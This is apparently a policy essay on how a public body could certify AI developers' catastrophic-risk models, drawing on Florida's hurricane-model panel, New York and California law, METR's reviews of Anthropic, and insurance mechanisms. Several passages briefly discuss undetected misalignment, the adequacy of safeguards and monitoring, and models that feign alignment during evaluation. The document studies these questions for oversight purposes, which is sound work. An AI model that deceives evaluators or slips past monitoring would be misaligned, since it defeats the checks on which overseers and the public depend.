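California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to describe how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law makes developers' methods more visible but lets them choose which methods to use.

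New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about in certain ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

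New York's definition specifies the size of the loss but not its probability. Insurance law specifies both. For example, a European insurer must be able to survive a year's losses with 99.5% probability. If one AI developer estimated a 0.1% yearly chance of such an incident and another estimated 2%, New York's definition would not settle whether either risk was "material". A certifier could review both calculations without a probability threshold, but a regulator would need one to act on the results.

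The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Developers must register and publish a framework if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even a $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of a covered developer's yearly revenue.

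New York nevertheless has several parts of a certification system. Its new AI oversight office, DIGIT, belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurers and so has experience with companies whose figures depend on models. A new research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, according to 張, and the state plans to involve more than 80 researchers. The centre could do the work that Florida's Professional Team does, and a separate panel could vote on whether to accept each model. New York would still have to write standards for risk models and give someone the power to reject a model.

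DIGIT must also publish annual reports and recommend changes to the law (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), so it has a regular chance to propose such standards. A separate unit under the state's attorney general will enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

AEI argues that mandatory transparency should come first because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against fixed numerical limits, but a weaker one against standards like Florida's M-1, which lets developers choose their own version of the storm record if they justify the choice. Such a standard can last through several generations of AI because developers can change their methods as long as they justify the new ones.

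A state certifier would also face a legal risk that Florida's panel does not. A 1945 federal law leaves most insurance regulation to the states, but no similar law protects state regulation of AI. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the White House told Spangler that a "patchwork" of state rules would hold back American innovation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. Congress could override a state's certification system soon after the state built it.

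At the federal level, outside review is voluntary. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). On that timetable, they will choose their auditors before the standards are due, whereas Florida adopts its catastrophe model standards a year before developers submit their models.

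### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

The closest thing to a public audit of an AI risk model is the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI was low.

Anthropic makes its argument mostly in words rather than numbers. The misalignment section of the *Risk Report* has eight numbered claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed. Another is that if a model does have it, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

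These two claims combine like steps in a risk model. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and gives the safeguards a 60% chance of working. If such misalignment always led to catastrophe when the safeguards failed, the risk of catastrophe would be 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. Another reader might choose 1% and 75%, which gives 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.25%. The first estimate is eight times the second, although both readers accept the same claims. A certifier could ask for the numbers and then test which one affects the result more.

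Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they call their review relatively lightweight. They did not have the wider access to staff and systems that Anthropic has since promised to METR. Florida's auditors, by comparison, inspect code and supervise live runs.

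Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. They thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The public could not see all the evidence behind those conclusions. Anthropic left some examples out of its published report, and Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that these examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

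A Florida panel would probably have had to reject a hurricane model after a review like METR's, which agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the argument for it. The panel decides whether a developer has shown that its model meets each standard, and a plausible conclusion does not make up for inadequate evidence. METR could both agree and criticise because no decision depended on a single verdict. This gave readers more information than a vote would have, but it also meant that Anthropic did not have to correct the argument before continuing.

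METR also had no published list of requirements to check, and it assessed the case that Anthropic chose to make. Another reviewer could have focused on different weaknesses, and another developer could have made a different kind of argument. Florida avoids this variation by asking every developer the same questions on the same forms.

Anthropic also sets the thresholds for its own risk assessments. The August report announces updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Mowshowitz relays a complaint that the company had earlier dropped from its safety policy a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. The changes may well be sensible, but Anthropic made them itself, whereas a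 hurricane modeller who wants a different standard has to persuade a public panel.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The Florida panel would settle a dispute like this by a vote, but no outside body has the power to settle one over Anthropic's thresholds.

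METR's reviews can still change what a developer publishes. In May 2026, METR released an original and an updated review of an earlier Anthropic report, and expected the company to revise the public version as the updated review anticipated (METR, 2026). This resembles the stage in Florida's process when developers correct deficiencies, although no public body set Anthropic a deadline.

METR has also piloted a common assessment, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot examined the risk from misaligned AI agents inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, over the same month. A certifier could build on this pilot to write questions that apply to every developer.

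### Insurance for AI catastrophes

Insurers could demand certified risk models before they cover AI developers, but many would rather avoid the risk, and an insurer that excludes AI doesn't need a model of AI losses. In January 2026, Verisk, which builds catastrophe models and drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies.

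A law could bring insurers back by making cover compulsory, as US law does for nuclear power. Operators of large reactors must buy a set amount of private liability cover, and if an accident costs more than that, all of them contribute to the excess, up to a legal limit. If AI developers shared losses through a similar pool, each would have a financial reason to examine the others' risk models. But the developers are competitors, so an independent reviewer would have to see their secrets on the pool's behalf.

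Compulsory cover would also give insurers a reason to study moderate disasters more carefully than the worst ones, because a policy with a limit of, say, $500 million pays no more than that however large the loss.

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Total harm | Expected harm to society | Expected cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattack | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
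| Global catastrophe | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million | $0.5 million |

The global catastrophe accounts for 91% of the expected harm to society but only 9% of the insurer's expected cost. If the true probability of the catastrophe were three times the estimate, the insurer's expected cost would rise by $1 million and the expected harm to society by $200 million. The insurer might reasonably spend most of its time on the cyberattack, so a public certifier would still have to examine the losses above the limit.

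Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money. Investors in such a bond lose some or all of their capital if a defined disaster happens, and earn a high rate of interest if it does not. Suppose an AI developer issues a $100 million bond and its risk model gives a 1% yearly chance of total loss. Investors should expect to lose $1 million a year on average and will want at least that much in interest. If the true chance is 3%, their expected loss is $3 million a year.

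If an AI developer issued a catastrophe bond, it would want a low estimate of the risk so that it paid less interest, while investors would want a high one. This conflict can expose a weak model, but only if investors can examine the model independently. Hurricane bonds usually rely on an analysis from a specialist modelling firm. For AI, the developer would hold much of the evidence, and few outside firms could check it. The bond would also need a clear definition of the event that triggers a payout. Investors and the developer might agree that a disaster killed more than fifty people and still argue in court about whether AI had "materially contributed" to it.

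Insurers and investors need scenarios for disasters that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from terrorism insurance. Under a federal programme that supports this insurance, the US government periodically sends insurers a detailed description of an imaginary attack and asks what it would cost them. In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta. The instructions gave the coordinates, the amount of caesium and the wind direction, and insurers estimated their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation.

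Carpenter and colleagues propose that permanent teams write scenarios like this for AI, that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and that the process then repeat. They divide catastrophes into events that have happened, events that people have imagined but not yet seen, and events nobody has imagined. Each round of writing moves some events out of the last group, so that underwriters can at least estimate their probability and cost.

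Their model treats total losses as the sum of the losses from events that arrive at random. In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss is the rate of events multiplied by the average loss from each. Suppose past AI incidents occurred twice a year and cost $5 million each, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. The scenario writers then add a power-grid attack with a yearly rate of 0.01 and a loss of $4 billion, which adds $40 million a year and brings the total to $50 million. An estimate based only on past incidents would miss that $40 million, and both estimates omit losses from events that nobody has thought of.

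Carpenter and colleagues say the scenario writers and the underwriters should work independently. This probably helps because people who have spent weeks on a vivid story may start to find it probable. The underwriters can also lower an estimate when a scenario depends on too many unlikely steps.

The terrorism exercise is a limited precedent because insurers are asked what the Atlanta attack would cost, not how likely it is. They can answer from their records of buildings and workers near the site. An AI regulator could likewise send every developer the same scenario and compare their estimates of the harm, as Florida compares models on identical storms. The probabilities are harder to estimate and would need a separate source. Carpenter and colleagues take no position on which form of regulation should use the results.

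Insurance supervisors might check some of these models even without an AI law. If a British insurer sold cover for AI disasters and included those disasters in its internal model, the PRA would have to consider whether the insurer understood the risk and could justify its assumptions. But the PRA supervises the insurer, not the AI developer, so it might be unable to see the evidence behind the most important estimate. Its review would also protect the insurer's policyholders, not other people an AI disaster might harm.

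### Keeping up with new AI systems

Florida's reviews take six to nine months, and its standards change every two years. AI developers could release new systems several times in that period. Even METR's reviews, which involved no vote or second visit, came out more than three months after the date of the models they covered.

A certifier could review the structure of a risk model separately from its inputs. It would review the full structure perhaps once a year, including the list of scenarios, the way the factors combine and the rules for using expert estimates. The developer would enter new test scores or data on attacks each quarter, when it already has to file a risk assessment in New York. Auditors would check the new inputs without reviewing the structure again.

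The certifier would need a rule for deciding which changes are too large for this short procedure. Florida's 1% limit for errors would be too strict, because an AI risk estimate may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The certifier could require a full review if the central estimate doubles, a new type of attack appears, or AI systems reach the top of a benchmark that the model depends on. In the quiz example from the previous section, a rise in expected harm from $600 to $700 would need only a note, but a rise to $1,300 would require a full review by the auditors. The auditors should also investigate large changes that cancel out, as the PRA does, since a developer could double the uplift and halve the number of attempts without changing the total.

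### Finding enough experts

Few people understand both advanced AI systems and the mathematics of rare disasters. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for evaluators who know how tests can go wrong, for example when a model pretends to share its developer's aims. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that questions remain about the science of evaluation and the field's independence.

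METR has placed six evaluators inside Anthropic, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). If each of the six companies in the White House accord needed a team of that size, they would need 36 evaluators in total. Florida uses a team of eleven to audit all its catastrophe model developers, but those auditors visit for only a few days and check models that change slowly.

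A certifier could reduce the shortage by dividing the work. A statistician can check a sensitivity analysis without knowing how to train an AI system, and an actuary can check how a model converts successful attacks into losses. AI specialists would then have more time to check how the model estimates real ability from proxy scores. Universities could lend staff for a fixed period, as New York's research centre might.

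Long placements can also bring evaluators too close to the company they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that the company can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks METR might have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

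The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer while its access depends on a contract, though a statute could remove that dependence. METR's ties to AI developers are harder to avoid, because many of the people who know these systems well have worked or lived near the people who build them. METR was still willing to call Anthropic's report inadequate, which is some evidence that the ties have not stopped it from criticizing developers. Florida bans private contact between catastrophe model developers and auditors outside the review, but a team embedded at an AI company could hardly work that way. A certifier could instead rotate the embedded staff and leave the certification decision to people who have never worked at the company.

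### Paying the reviewers

Anthropic has also chosen the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, although it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Accenture is also the biggest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool, so it has a wider business relationship to protect.

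Money is probably not the main obstacle. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, while Florida's panel spent an average of about $330,000 a year in its first 12 years. The comparison is rough because Accenture will test AI systems as well as review documents, but a small part of the $200 million could pay for a public panel.

Deciding who controls the money for reviews is harder. New York already charges registration fees, according to 張. A state could set such a fee high enough to pay for reviews and assign the reviewers itself, so that no developer could reward a lenient reviewer with more work. Larger developers could pay more, since their systems would probably need longer reviews. The state would also have to bar reviewers, for some years, from taking other contracts with developers whose systems they review.

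### Handling results that are too dangerous to publish

The confidential information in a hurricane model is mostly commercial, but an AI risk model may also contain information that would help an attacker, such as which step of making a weapon an AI system explains best. Anthropic cites both danger and commercial sensitivity as reasons for keeping evidence private.

Safety and commercial reasons for withholding information call for different treatment, and a developer should not be able to present one as the other. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This could serve safety, since faster competitors might take more risks, but it also protects Anthropic's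 business. An outside official could decide such cases instead of the company.

METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A certifier could require every reviewer to publish a similar table, with one entry for each standard. The public would then know, for example, that a model met the standard on expert estimates but that the evidence for this was secret.

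The people who decide whether to certify a model need to see the evidence, even if the public cannot. Florida's closed sessions and California's confidentiality agreements both allow this for trade secrets. For dangerous biological results, a certifier might need members with security clearance and a second team to repeat the most important checks. Anthropic has already shared some material this way, giving METR five passages that it had removed from the public version of an earlier report on sabotage (METR, 2026).

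Bot Mutiny notes that New York protects incident reports more broadly, by exempting them from the state's public records law. The exemption may encourage developers to report incidents, but outside researchers need the data to check whether predicted losses match real ones. The state could publish yearly counts of incidents by type and size, without technical details, and require certified risk models to account for those counts.
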